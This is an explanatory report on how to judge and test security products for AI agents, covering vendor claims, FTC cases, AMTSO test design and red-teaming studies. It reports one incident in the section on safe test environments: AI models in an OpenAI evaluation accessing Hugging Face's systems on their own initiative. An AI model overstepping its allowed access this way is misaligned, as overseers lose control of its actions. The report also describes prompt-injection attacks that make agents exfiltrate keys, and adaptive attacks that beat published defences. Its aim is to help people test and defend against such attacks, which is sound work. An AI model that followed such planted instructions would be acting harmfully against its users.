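F5 sells products that deliver and protect applications, including a guardrail called F5 AI Guardrails. In March 2026, F5 (2026) announced that the guardrail had blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks (98.36%) in a test that F5 commissioned from the laboratory SecureIQLab. The company also uses the result on a sales page, *AI Security with evidence*, under the heading "Buzzwords don't block threats".

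A test with a stated number of attacks is much better evidence than a slogan. F5 also says that it had no part in designing or running the test. Its public pages answer some of a buyer's questions:

| Question | What F5's pages say |
|---|---|
| What were the attacks? | Ten categories, including prompt injection, data leakage, harmful content and model extraction |
| Did the attacks adapt to the product? | F5 refers to "known adversarial techniques" and does not mention any revision against the product |
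| What configuration did the laboratory use? | No description |
| How many legitimate requests did the product block? | No figure |
| Did the laboratory attack a real agent with tools? | A score of 98.68% for "excessive agency", but no description of an agent or its tools |

F5 offers the laboratory's full report for download, and a buyer should look for the missing answers there. Until the buyer finds them, the headline number supports only the conclusion that the product recognised nearly all of a large collection of known attacks.

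The collection covers more than attacks on agents. Two of the highest scores are for toxic output (99.72%) and for harmful content and bias (99.67%), which matter for a public chatbot but have little to do with a stolen key. The prompt injection score is 99.33%. F5 describes prompt injection as inputs that attackers craft to override the system's instructions, which sounds like direct injection. It gives no separate score for indirect injection, the kind used in the ticket case.

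F5 says the number of attacks gives "statistical confidence". If the attacks were independent, the sampling error would be only about 0.2 percentage points either way. But a large sample can't compensate for kinds of attack that are missing from the test. In Liu's comparison of detectors, for example, PIGuard caught nearly every attack in one benchmark and almost none in another.

F5's second test also gave a different result. SecureIQLab tested AI Guardrails together with F5's web application firewall, using about 2,000 attacks and harmless requests. F5 reports that the combination blocked 95% of the prompt injection attacks. That means it missed 5%, more than seven times the 0.67% missed in the other test. Both figures could be correct, since the tests may have used different attacks and settings, but a buyer who saw only one would think it was more precise than it is.

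F5's best evidence is probably another result from the second test. The web firewall alone blocked 19% of attacks on AI applications, and adding AI Guardrails raised this to 97%. Unlike the larger test, this comparison shows how much the new product contributed. It also supports the vendors' argument that some older tools miss attacks on AI.

The lack of a false positive rate is the most serious omission. All 19,679 cases in the larger test were attacks, so a filter that blocked every message would have scored 100%. F5 promises protection "without excessive false positives" on its product page but doesn't define "excessive." The second test included harmless requests, and F5 reports "false positive avoidance" of 93.4%, but only for the web firewall. Vendors can publish false positive results, as Palo Alto Networks does beside its score in another SecureIQLab test, of cloud firewalls.

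The value of a test also depends on whether it used a real agent. A laboratory can send a filter the text "delete the customer database" and count a block as a success. With a live agent, it can establish whether the model would have tried to delete anything, whether the product stopped the tool call, and whether the database was left intact. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, from Mozilla.ai, reports that some open guardrails showed promise at detecting indirect prompt injection but left critical gaps in checking agents' tool calls. Those were other products, so the finding isn't direct evidence about F5's, but it is a good reason not to assume that a product's score on prompts predicts how well it checks actions.

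F5's own summary does not meet a standard that F5 helped to write. The testing firm NSS Labs developed *Evaluating enterprise AI security* with F5, Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft. It says vendors should disclose their test method, the limits of its coverage and the trade-off with false positives. F5's *Setting the standard* (2026) acknowledges that the industry has no broadly accepted, rigorous standards for establishing whether AI security controls work. F5 published it five days before the announcement of its 98.36% score.

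A buyer could reasonably ask F5 for the settings used, the number of attacks in each category, a score for indirect injection, and results for the same settings on legitimate traffic. The buyer should also ask who paid for any SecureIQLab score, because the lab has a separate method for non-commissioned product comparisons, described in its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0*.

### Defences without public evidence

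Agent makers also advertise defences, but outsiders can check few of them. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scored 100 agents on how easily an attacker could compromise them, how much damage could follow, and how good their defences were. It found no public evidence for 83% of the defences claimed.

The figure covers defences in the agents themselves, such as a coding agent's sandbox, not products like Defender or Falcon Guardian. It also doesn't mean that 83% of the defences fail. Neelou explained in Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* that verification required evidence from public sources, not confidential vendor documents, so an agent maker may have a good sandbox but not publish the details.

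Not all of the other 17% have been proven against attacks, because Neelou and colleagues accept published research, code that outsiders can inspect, and documented compliance as evidence. A company can document that it follows a procedure without showing that an attacker would fail.

Help Net Security calls the study independent, but it comes from Adversa, which sells AI security and benefits if buyers think agents are poorly defended. A separate weakness in the method is that the agents' defence scores seem to rest largely on claims that outsiders can't check, since the 83% is a share of the defence credits that Neelou and colleagues awarded. The study also reports that sandboxing cuts "residual risk" by a factor of about 2.6. That number comes from the scoring system, so a buyer shouldn't expect 2.6 times fewer successful attacks.

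The advice from Neelou and colleagues is more useful than the ranking. They recommend scoring each agent twice, as the vendor ships it and as the customer will configure it, because the results can differ widely. They also warn that an agent with few published vulnerabilities may have received little scrutiny. The same caution applies to a security vendor that advertises "no known bypasses", so a buyer should ask who has tried to find one and for how long.

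The study found that evidence was weakest for the defences that do most to limit damage, such as isolating the commands an agent runs. A company can check some of these defences itself. For example, if an agent maker claims that its sandbox keeps the agent out of the folder where keys are stored, the security team can put a decoy key there and ask the agent to read it.

### The legal duty to support a claim

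In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a case against Evolv Technologies, which makes walk-through scanners that use AI to find weapons and had them in more than 800 schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. After school officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%.

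A second charge concerned a test report from a sports security centre, which Evolv had advertised as the work of a "fully independent third party". According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the complaint alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment and had worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report. Evolv had also sponsored luncheons at the centre's conferences. Nothing suggests that F5 did anything similar, but the case shows why a buyer should ask what part a vendor played in a test, including in editing the results.

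Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars the company from making claims about detection, false alarms or test results unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The order defines such evidence as evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, by methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. Certain schools could cancel their contracts, but Ferguson notes that the order did not require Evolv to return money it had already received.

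The duty to have evidence applies to other advertisers as well. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) said that a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim, stated or implied, before publishing it. If an advertisement uses the phrase "tests prove", the company must have at least the level of support it advertises. Evidence gathered later may persuade the agency not to bring a case, but it doesn't cure the original violation. Approval from an industry body doesn't automatically protect the company either.

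In 2025 the FTC applied the duty to Workado, which sold software that it said could recognise AI-written text with more than 98% accuracy. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that the model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, while customers submitted marketing text. On AI-generated text that was not academic, it was right about 53% of the time. The FTC later approved a final order that requires Workado to have supporting evidence when it makes a claim. The accuracy of prompt-injection detectors can also depend on the test material, as PIGuard's uneven results showed.

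The agency has continued to bring such cases. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. It had accused them of deceiving customers about an "AI-powered" marketing service that supposedly listened to people's conversations.

None of these cases concerned a product that secures agents, and it is uncertain how the agency would judge one. Whether a claim has a reasonable basis depends partly on how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable, and experts have not yet agreed on how to test agent security. The agency acts case by case, after claims are published, so a claim that has gone unchallenged for a year is no more likely to be true.

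Under US law, a vendor that advertises an objective result should already have evidence for it when the claim is published. A buyer can ask for that evidence, and an honest vendor should be able to provide it easily. If a claim decides the purchase, the buyer can also ask to put it in the contract, with a right to leave if the product fails an agreed test. Schools with Evolv scanners got a right to leave their contracts only after a regulator obtained it for them.

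### Making a claim testable

Palo Alto Networks says agentic endpoint security works by "stopping malicious actions and prompt injections before they occur". No test could prove this wrong, because the sentence doesn't specify which injections, in which agent, or how often. "Before they occur" could also mean either that the product removes the planted instructions before the model receives them, or that it lets them through and blocks the command that follows.

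To turn the sentence into something a test can contradict, a buyer has to fill in five details. The numbers here are invented, and a company would choose its own:

| Detail | Original wording | Testable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | "prompt injections" | Instructions in a ticket comment to send a private key to an outside address, with half the comments revised after earlier ones failed |
| Agent | none | A named version of Claude Code with a shell and an MCP server for tickets |
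| Configuration | none | A named version of Koi in blocking mode, on Windows 11, with a written list of its rules |
| Outcome | "stopping" | The key does not reach the outside address |
| Error rate | none | At least 95% of attacks prevented, and at most 1% of legitimate tasks interrupted |

The vendor and the buyer could then agree on this statement:

> In this configuration, Koi will stop a decoy private key from leaving the laptop in at least 190 of 200 attacks made through ticket comments, counting only attacks in which the model tries to send the key. With the same settings, Koi will interrupt at most 10 of 1,000 legitimate support tasks.

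An alert that arrives after the key has leaked counts as a failure. The false positive limit applies to whole tasks, not single tool calls.

Koi might meet this target with a single rule that blocks access to the key folder. That would be a legitimate success, and the written list of rules would show how it did so. The same rule would not protect internal notes, so a company worried about those needs a second statement with its own attacks and error rate.

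## Designing a fair test of an agent security product

Once a buyer and a vendor have agreed on a testable claim, they still have to test it fairly. A careless test can pass a product that does almost nothing or fail one that works well.

An AMTSO working group wrote the guidelines within a few months, and AMTSO (2026) invited public comments until July 20. According to AMTSO's *Documents* page, the guidelines were adopted and published on September 2, 2026. The June draft (version 0.1) sets out a procedure covering every stage of a test, though the adopted text may differ. The draft sets no pass mark and no minimum number of attacks or repetitions, leaving the tester to choose them.

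### Starting from the claim

AMTSO wants the scope of a test to follow from what the vendor claims the product does. A laboratory should test a product for coding agents with attacks in code repositories and tickets, and a product for consumers' browser assistants with attacks in web pages and forms. If it uses the same general collection of attacks for both, it will penalise each product for missing attacks that the vendor never claimed it would catch, and may reward it for stopping attacks that its buyers will never face.

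This rule is fair to the vendor, but a product can score well under it and still miss attacks that matter to the buyer. For instance, AMTSO would not mark down a product for missing an instruction in a screenshot if the product doesn't process images. A company whose agents read screenshots should still count that miss against the product.

The claim also determines how much of each attack to run. In a staged test, the tester might send a poisoned ticket comment to a filter and record the verdict. In an end-to-end test, an agent reads the comment and the tester checks whether the private key reaches an outside server. Staged tests are cheaper and help locate a weakness, but a verdict on one stage doesn't show whether the full attack would have exposed the key. AMTSO recommends using both kinds and labelling each result.

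AMTSO lists five attack routes, roughly in order of importance: direct input, content the agent retrieves, malicious tools, harmful outbound actions, and instructions that persist in memory or spread to other agents. Testers with limited time should start at the top of the list. A company whose agents mostly read customers' tickets could reasonably start with retrieved content instead, since its own staff write the direct input.

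The tester should also record who supplied the attacks. If most came from one vendor, that vendor's product has probably encountered them before, so AMTSO advises against giving any single vendor's attacks too much weight.

### A safe place to attack an agent

AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* warns that testing production agents with real attacks can trigger tool calls, corrupt memory or expose sensitive data. Agents can also get out of a separate test environment. In July 2026, AI models in an OpenAI evaluation accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on their own initiative, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026). OpenAI was testing its models' capabilities rather than a security product, but anyone who gives an agent tools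 and a network connection for a test has to contain it.

*Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials that the tester can revoke quickly, and a shutdown procedure that the operators have tested. The directorate also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

To test the support-ticket theft, a laboratory can use a decoy key and its own upload server, as in the coverage trial, along with a copy of the ticket system containing invented customers. The theft succeeds if the decoy key reaches the server. AMTSO prefers this kind of observation to the vendor's account. A tester who relied only on the product's log might record a block even though the key had already left.

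The test environment should resemble a real one. AMTSO suggests that a test with a coding agent include a repository, build scripts, placeholder secrets and realistic permissions. On an almost empty laptop, a product could flag every file read without disrupting legitimate work. The tester should also check how the product treats the upload server. If the server has an internal address, the product may trust it and allow an upload that it would block if the server were on the open internet.

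Finally, the tester records the version and settings of the agent, the model and the product. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether a score changed because the product improved or because the model became more cautious.

### Confirming that each attack works

Before judging the product, the tester runs every attack with the product switched off, because attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to the product. For example, the upload server may be down, or an updated model may no longer follow the malicious instructions. AMTSO normally accepts an attack as valid only if it can cause harm with the product off.

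A tester who skips this step can overrate or underrate the product. If the tester counts attacks that caused no harm, those that would have failed anyway count as successes for the product. If the tester counts alerts, the same attacks count as misses when the product doesn't flag them, although there was nothing to stop.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) give an example of the first mistake in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They ran a standard attack from the AgentDojo benchmark on an agent that used GPT-5 Mini, first with no added defence and then with each of seven defences separately. The attack never succeeded. Any of the seven developers could have used this result to claim perfect protection, even if their defence did nothing. The researchers also ran an attack that adapted to its target, and it succeeded in 75% of cases against the undefended agent.

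Legitimate tasks need the same check. If the agent can't finish a task without the product, testers should not blame the product when the task fails. AMTSO also suggests repeating the whole check after the test, in case a model or a tool changed in the meantime.

A model's behavior varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may still work. Before the test begins, the tester needs a rule for deciding which attacks are valid. For example, an attack could count as valid if it causes harm in at least one of five runs without the security product.

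### Six possible outcomes

Besides prevention, detection and model refusal, AMTSO distinguishes three further outcomes. In the ticket test, the six would look like this:

| Outcome | What happens | Credit for the product |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | The product stops the key from reaching the outside server | Prevention |
| Detected but not prevented | The product raises an alert, but the key arrives | Detection only |
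| Model refusal | The model declines to send the key, and the product does nothing | None |
| Model recognition | The model remarks that the comment looks suspicious, but the key arrives | None |
| Missed | The key arrives and the product raises no alert | None |
| Inconclusive | The records conflict, or the ticket server crashed | None, but the tester reports the number |

Model recognition needs its own category because it can be mistaken for a defence. A program that scored the agent's answers by searching for words like "suspicious" would count it as a successful defence, even though the attacker has the key. Inconclusive cases need a category too. If the tester left them out without saying so, a product that often crashed the agent during an attack could look better than it is.

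A fair test scores a product on the harm it stops, wherever it steps in. AMTSO would give the same score to a gateway, a hook and an endpoint sensor that protect the user equally well. Scoring only the first stage would favour text filters over products that control actions, even though buyers of either want the same result.

A late block leaves more time for something else to go wrong. For example, the agent might print the key into a shared log before the product blocks the upload. Testers can account for this by listing every relevant harm before the test, including exposure in the log, and checking for each one. This is better than giving extra points for an early block, which would reward the product's design whether or not it had prevented more harm.

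Approval prompts are harder to score. AMTSO counts a request for user approval as a form of prevention but wants testers to report it separately from automatic blocking. Since people often approve unsafe requests, a test that assumes the user always refuses would overstate the protection. The laboratory can have real people answer the prompts, or publish how many cases depended on a prompt.

### Counting the results of 100 attacks

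Suppose a laboratory prepares 100 ticket attacks to test a product. In preliminary runs without the product, 80 of the attacks cause harm at least once. The other 20 never do, perhaps because they rely on a tool the agent doesn't have.

The laboratory then makes a fresh run without the product, followed by a run with it:

| Result | Without the product | With the product |
|---|---|---|
| Attack could not work | 20 | 20 |
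| Model refused | 24 | 24 |
| Product prevented the harm | 0 | 36 |
| Harm, with an alert | 0 | 8 |
| Harm, without an alert | 56 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Without the product, 56 of the 100 attacks cause harm, because 20 cannot work and the model refuses another 24. With the product on, 20 cause harm, so the product prevents 36 of 56 harmful outcomes, or 64%. Saying it "blocked 80%" would wrongly credit it with stopping the 44 attacks that fail without it.

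The careless method would give a score of 44% even with no product installed, because 44 attacks cause no harm in the unprotected run.

Correcting only one of the errors still gives a wrong figure. If the tester removes the 20 dead attacks but still counts the model's refusals as successes, the score is 60 of 80, or 75%. Dividing the product's 36 successes by all 80 working attacks gives 45%, which is unfair to the product because the model had already refused 24 of them. The 8 alerts belong in a separate figure. The product detected or prevented 44 of the 56 remaining attacks (79%), but in 8 of those the attacker still got the key.

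The laboratory also needs a fresh run without the product to set the baseline. It chose the 80 attacks because each had worked at least once, so the runs used to choose them would exaggerate how often they work. A baseline from those runs would overstate the harm without the product and make the product look more effective than it is.

Comparing harm with and without the product also works for products that intervene early. A filter that reads each comment before the model does might block 51 of the 80 working attacks. The model would then read the other 29, refuse 9 and carry out 20. The first product blocked only 36 attacks, but both products reduce thefts from 56 to 20. The filter's count is higher because it includes about 15 attacks that the model would have refused anyway.

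A product can also cause a refusal, for example by adding a warning to the text the model reads. AMTSO allows credit for this if the tester can show that the product caused the refusal. If refusals repeatedly rose from 24 to 40 when the product was on, the product would deserve credit for about 16 of them.

The 64% applies only to this agent and model. If the company switched to a model that refused none of the 80 attacks, and the product still prevented the same share, about 29 attacks would cause harm. The share could change, though, because the attacks the first model refused may have been cruder than the rest and easier for the product to catch.

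### Legitimate tasks, resets and repeats

A product that blocked every action would prevent all 56 harmful outcomes, so the test also needs legitimate tasks. AMTSO recommends authorised tasks that resemble an attack, such as a large export to an approved internal destination or a developer's request to search for exposed credentials. Few products would interrupt an easy task such as correcting a spelling mistake, so easy tasks would not show whether a product wrongly blocks legitimate work. For the ticket agent, one good task is handling a real customer's comment that quotes an error message containing a command.

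The tester should publish false positives separately from the attack results, because in a combined score a product could make up for interrupting a tenth of all work by catching a few more attacks. The tester should also publish how much delay the product adds. AMTSO suggests timing the same work with the product off, in monitoring mode and in blocking mode.

Between attacks, the tester resets the conversation, the agent's memory, the files and the test servers, because one attack can otherwise affect the next. An "always allow" answer given in the third attack might let the seventh through. Skipping the reset can also make the product look better than it is. If the product records the upload server's address from the first theft, it may block the next 30 uploads by address alone, and the tester would count 30 successes instead of one.

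A malicious tool may behave harmlessly when the user installs it and change a week later. To detect the change, a product has to remember the earlier version. Clearing the product's memory between the two stages removes the evidence it needs, so AMTSO wants the report to state what the tester reset and kept.

The tester also has to run each attack several times. The same model may refuse an attack once and obey it the next time, so an attack can look harmless by luck in a single run with the product on. AMTSO asks for the full spread of outcomes, such as "prevented in three runs, model refusal in one, missed in one". Alternating protected and unprotected runs also makes sense. If the laboratory did all the unprotected runs on Monday and the provider updated the model before the protected runs on Tuesday, the effects of the update would be attributed to the product.

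### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed test uses the same list of attacks for every product. It is easy to repeat, and two laboratories can compare their results. But a real attacker who fails can rewrite the ticket comment and try again, and a vendor can tune its product to a list that doesn't change. In an adaptive test, the attacker, who may be a person or a program, tries a text, sees how far it gets and revises it to get past the particular defence.

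Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Some defences added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on examples of attacks, some filtered text, and some relied on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly didn't know about. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

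For the defences meant for agents, the main attacker was an automated search in which a language model proposed new texts based on the results of earlier ones, with up to 800 tries per case. The cases came from 80 combinations of a task and an attack in AgentDojo. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, some of the results were:

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
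|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI's detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The adaptive attack got past MELON in nine cases out of ten, though a buyer with only the fixed results would conclude that MELON and PIGuard stop everything. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and flags any tool call that occurs in both runs, since such a call probably came from planted text. PIGuard resisted the adaptive attack best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without a defence.

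The attacker in this experiment had advantages that a stranger writing a ticket comment would lack. The search program received the text filters' scores after each try, while the stranger may never learn what the agent did. Nasr and colleagues defend this choice by citing the long-standing security principle that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works. Their results suggest that inside knowledge helps but isn't essential. With another model, Llama 3.3, the attacker beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing about the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

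The number of tries also matters to a company. When the attack on Gemini eventually worked, it took a median of 13 tries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. The success rates don't reflect any alerts raised along the way. If a product blocked and reported the first 45 comments, an analyst might well close the customer's account before the forty-sixth. A fair adaptive test should record the alerts as well as the final result.

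Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of their cases. They note that such defences suit only a limited range of tasks. Their results are therefore strong evidence against relying on a text filter alone, but they don't apply to a container that keeps the key folder out of the agent's reach.

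They also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers and $20,000 in prizes. In 29 cases that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded every time and the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each case and the program had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one did better than the program and two did worse.

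### The competition that CAISI analysed

A larger contest measured how well models resist indirect injection by themselves. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this red-teaming competition, in which participants attacked the models, with permission, to find their weaknesses. The security company Gray Swan hosted it, and AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute sponsored it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped with the analysis methods.

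In a three-week red-teaming competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, which appeared under random names so that participants could not single out a favourite target. The scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also gave the user a final answer that concealed it. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that participants found at least one successful attack on every model.

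These rates depended heavily on the definition of success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but in nearly half of those its answer did not pass the concealment test. A company whose key was stolen is harmed either way, and a product test that follows AMTSO would count the full 16% as harm.

A low success rate per attempt can also hide a serious weakness. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 320 for each of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. They broke 13 of the scenarios (35%). If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 80%. The successes were concentrated in a minority of scenarios, where the model was much weaker than its average suggests. Knowing which scenarios were broken, and after how many attempts, is therefore more useful than knowing the average.

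The participants had an easier task than most real attackers because they could read the agent's conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn with the agent.

In AMTSO's terms, the competition measured the baseline, since it compared models rather than security products. The models are about a year old, and developers have since replaced many of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions further rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. It also describes a separate three-week contest against agents as companies deploy them, which is closer to what a buyer of a security product needs.

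After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A laboratory that wants a fixed list of attacks to stay useful should therefore develop it against a strong model. A strong model would refuse nearly every attack on a list developed against a weak one, so the product would have almost nothing to do.

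### Why adaptive results are hard to compare

Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, argues that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security because neither their scenarios nor their attacks adapt. Zou works for Gray Swan, which runs adaptive competitions and may benefit from this argument, but the results from Nasr and colleagues support it. Adaptive tests also have a weakness, because the score depends on who attacks and how hard they try.

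In the human contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, compared with 23.8% when Prompt Guard was added. A text filter is unlikely to make an agent easier to trick, and the participants were not told which agents had a defence. More likely, different people attacked the two versions, or participants had learned more by the time they reached the one with the filter. A buyer who took the figures at face value would conclude that the filter makes the agent less secure.

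A few people can also dominate the results. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked in several scenarios with only small changes. The largest family, which came from one participant, worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. Without that participant, several models might have looked safer.

When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks unchanged against the same models, many failed. Publishing the attacks would let others check the results, but it would also help criminals and let vendors train their products on them. As a compromise, they published the test software and 95 attacks that had not worked on any of the proprietary models, and shared the full set only with the British and American institutes.

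### Combining the two kinds of test

A laboratory can use fixed attacks for comparison and adaptive ones for realism, provided it reports them separately. One workable design has four stages:

1. **Run a fixed list.** Every product faces the same attacks and the same legitimate tasks, after the baseline check. SC Media's *Inside the OWASP Agent Security Regression Harness Project* describes a tool that could help with this stage. It lets a company define its own scenarios and check whether its agents fail against known threats.
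2. **Give attackers an equal budget.** Each product gets the same attackers, the same number of attempts and the same information about how it works. The laboratory varies the order, so that no product always comes last, when the attackers have had the most practice. It also includes an agent with no product, without telling the attackers which one it is.
3. **Replay the successful attacks.** The laboratory saves an equal number of successful attacks from each product and runs them all against every product and against the unprotected agent. An attack revised against one product will naturally do well against that product, so the equal numbers prevent one product from facing more tailored attacks than the others.
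4. **Refresh the list.** The laboratory keeps some attacks private for the next test and retires those it has shown to vendors. The new list will be harder, so it should also rerun part of the old one to find out whether a lower score means a weaker product.

An automated attacker makes the second stage easier to repeat, because another laboratory can run the same program with the same number of attempts. But it may miss what a person would find, as happened in nearly a third of the cases that Nasr and colleagues compared. It can also exploit the scoring. In one of their experiments, the attacker raised its score by repeating a target phrase many times, which was no help in judging the defence. People therefore need to check the successes, as Nasr and colleagues did by hand for all of theirs.

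*The times, they are a-changing* (Liles, 2026) proposes continuous independent testing that combines adaptive attacks with repeatable evidence. Liles writes for Cisco, which sells security products, and acknowledges that further research must establish what works and what it costs to sustain. A company that can't afford human attackers for every product could test them all with the fixed list and use human attackers only on the two finalists.

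### What the laboratory should publish

AMTSO asks the laboratory to report the product's version and settings, the agent and model, and the number and source of the scenarios in each category. The results should show prevention and detection for each category, and list model refusals and false positives separately. The laboratory should also disclose any departure from its published method. A general statement of compliance doesn't replace these details. SecureIQLab, for example, designed its March 2026 plan to comply with AMTSO's standard for anti-malware tests, before the agentic guidelines existed.

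The laboratory keeps the prompts, tool calls and logs so that a vendor can dispute a result. When it finds a new way past a product, it should follow responsible disclosure, which normally means telling the vendor and giving it time to fix the problem before publishing anything an attacker could use.

The draft has no agreed way to weigh severity, so a distorted summary may count as much as a stolen key. Until AMTSO settles this, a laboratory can list results by type of harm and let buyers decide which harms matter to them.

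For the invented product, with further invented figures for the legitimate tasks and the adaptive round, a fair summary might read:

> With this agent, model and configuration, 56 attacks caused harm without the product and 20 with it. The product raised an alert in 8 of those 20 cases. It interrupted 9 of 300 legitimate tasks. In the adaptive round, ten attackers, each with 50 attempts per scenario, broke 11 of 20 scenarios with the product on and 18 with it off.

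## Who runs independent tests and who pays for them

A laboratory could follow that design exactly and still mislead buyers, for example by leaving out every product whose maker refused to pay. Laboratories usually call their tests independent, but independence depends on at least six decisions, and a vendor may control some of them and not others:

| Decision | What could go wrong if a vendor controls it |
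|---|---|
| Which products to include | The vendor leaves out its strongest competitor |
| Who pays | The laboratory wants another order, so it has a reason to please the customer |
| Who sees the attacks beforehand | The vendor writes rules for those particular attacks |
| Who configures each product | The vendor's product gets expert tuning and the others don't |
| Who can dispute a result or withdraw | The laboratory corrects only the mistakes that hurt the vendor, or a bad result disappears |
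| Who decides on publication | Buyers see only the good results |

One company can make all six decisions. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a guardrail called DKnownAI Guard with products from AWS, Microsoft and Lakera. The researchers all work for Beijing Caizhi Tech, which apparently makes DKnownAI Guard. That product came first, catching 96.5% of the risky texts and correctly passing 90.4% of the harmless ones. Those figures may be right, but the people who ran the comparison had an interest in the result.

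F5 scored 98.36% in a test it commissioned. It chose the product to be tested and paid for the test, but says it had no part in designing or running it.

### What AMTSO's standard certifies

AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (version 1.2, 2019) sets rules for laboratories and vendors, and is older and more formal than AMTSO's guidelines for agentic products. It requires a laboratory to announce its test plan at least five business days before testing starts. The final report must disclose who funded the test, how the laboratory obtained the products, which versions it used, any material conflicts of interest, and what other services it could have sold to the vendors. SecureIQLab's plan for AI security products follows version 1.3 of the standard, which may differ in its details.

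If a laboratory meets these requirements, AMTSO confirms that the test complies. The confirmation covers only the process, so a test made up entirely of easy attacks could comply. AMTSO itself warns that the standard does not assure the accuracy of the results. It commits to finishing its check within two business days of the end of a test, which is enough time to review documents and vendors' complaints but hardly enough to repeat the attacks.

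The standard gives vendors a choice of two roles. A "participant" can inspect how the laboratory configured its product and publish a comment on the results, at no extra charge. In return, it must tell the laboratory about conflicts of interest and any difference between the tested product and the one customers receive. A vendor that declines this role is "included". It can also ask the laboratory to leave its product out, but the laboratory may refuse unless the plan offers a right to opt out.

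Many vendors are included in tests without being participants. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026), the public record of a test of Windows security products, lists Avast and Avira as the only participants. The test also included six other vendors, among them Microsoft.

Several of the rules deal with cheating. A vendor may not revise its product during a test to influence the result, and a laboratory may not show the attacks in advance to only some vendors. If the company that commissioned a test also supplied or selected attacks for it, the report must disclose this.

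Other practices that a buyer might object to are allowed. Vendors may commission tests and pay entry fees, and a laboratory may let only its consultancy clients dispute results. If such a laboratory wrongly records the same blocked attack as a miss for a client's product and another vendor's, the client can get the mistake corrected, but the other vendor may never learn of it. The laboratory must disclose this kind of inequality next to the scores, so a buyer should read the notes under a ranking.

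Announcing tests in advance should make it harder for a vendor to commission several and publicise only the best. But under the standard, if a laboratory withdraws a test from AMTSO's process and never publishes it, AMTSO removes the test's notification and plan from its website. A buyer who finds one good result there can't tell how many unpublished tests preceded it.

AMTSO depends on the industry it oversees. It says it has more than 60 members, mainly security vendors and test laboratories, who elect its board. Of the 15 people in the working group for the 2019 standard, ten came from vendors and two from laboratories. According to a Wikipedia article reproduced on Surf Wiki, some testers have objected to the large share of vendors, and NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three vendors in an antitrust case that was later dismissed.

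Vendor involvement is useful because vendors know their products well and can spot a faulty test. Still, AMTSO's confirmation is best treated as a guarantee of disclosure. The report should give details of the funding, settings and method, which the buyer then has to judge.

### SecureIQLab's plan for AI security products

SecureIQLab's plan of March 2026 describes a comparison of AI security products that no vendor commissioned. On paper, the laboratory keeps control of most of the six decisions:

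| Decision | What SecureIQLab planned |
|---|---|
| Products | SecureIQLab selects them by market presence, analysts' coverage and novelty, and considered 18 |
| Funding | SecureIQLab pays for the test and can sell marketing rights to the results afterwards |
| Attacks | Everyone can read the aim of each scenario, and SecureIQLab gives further details on request |
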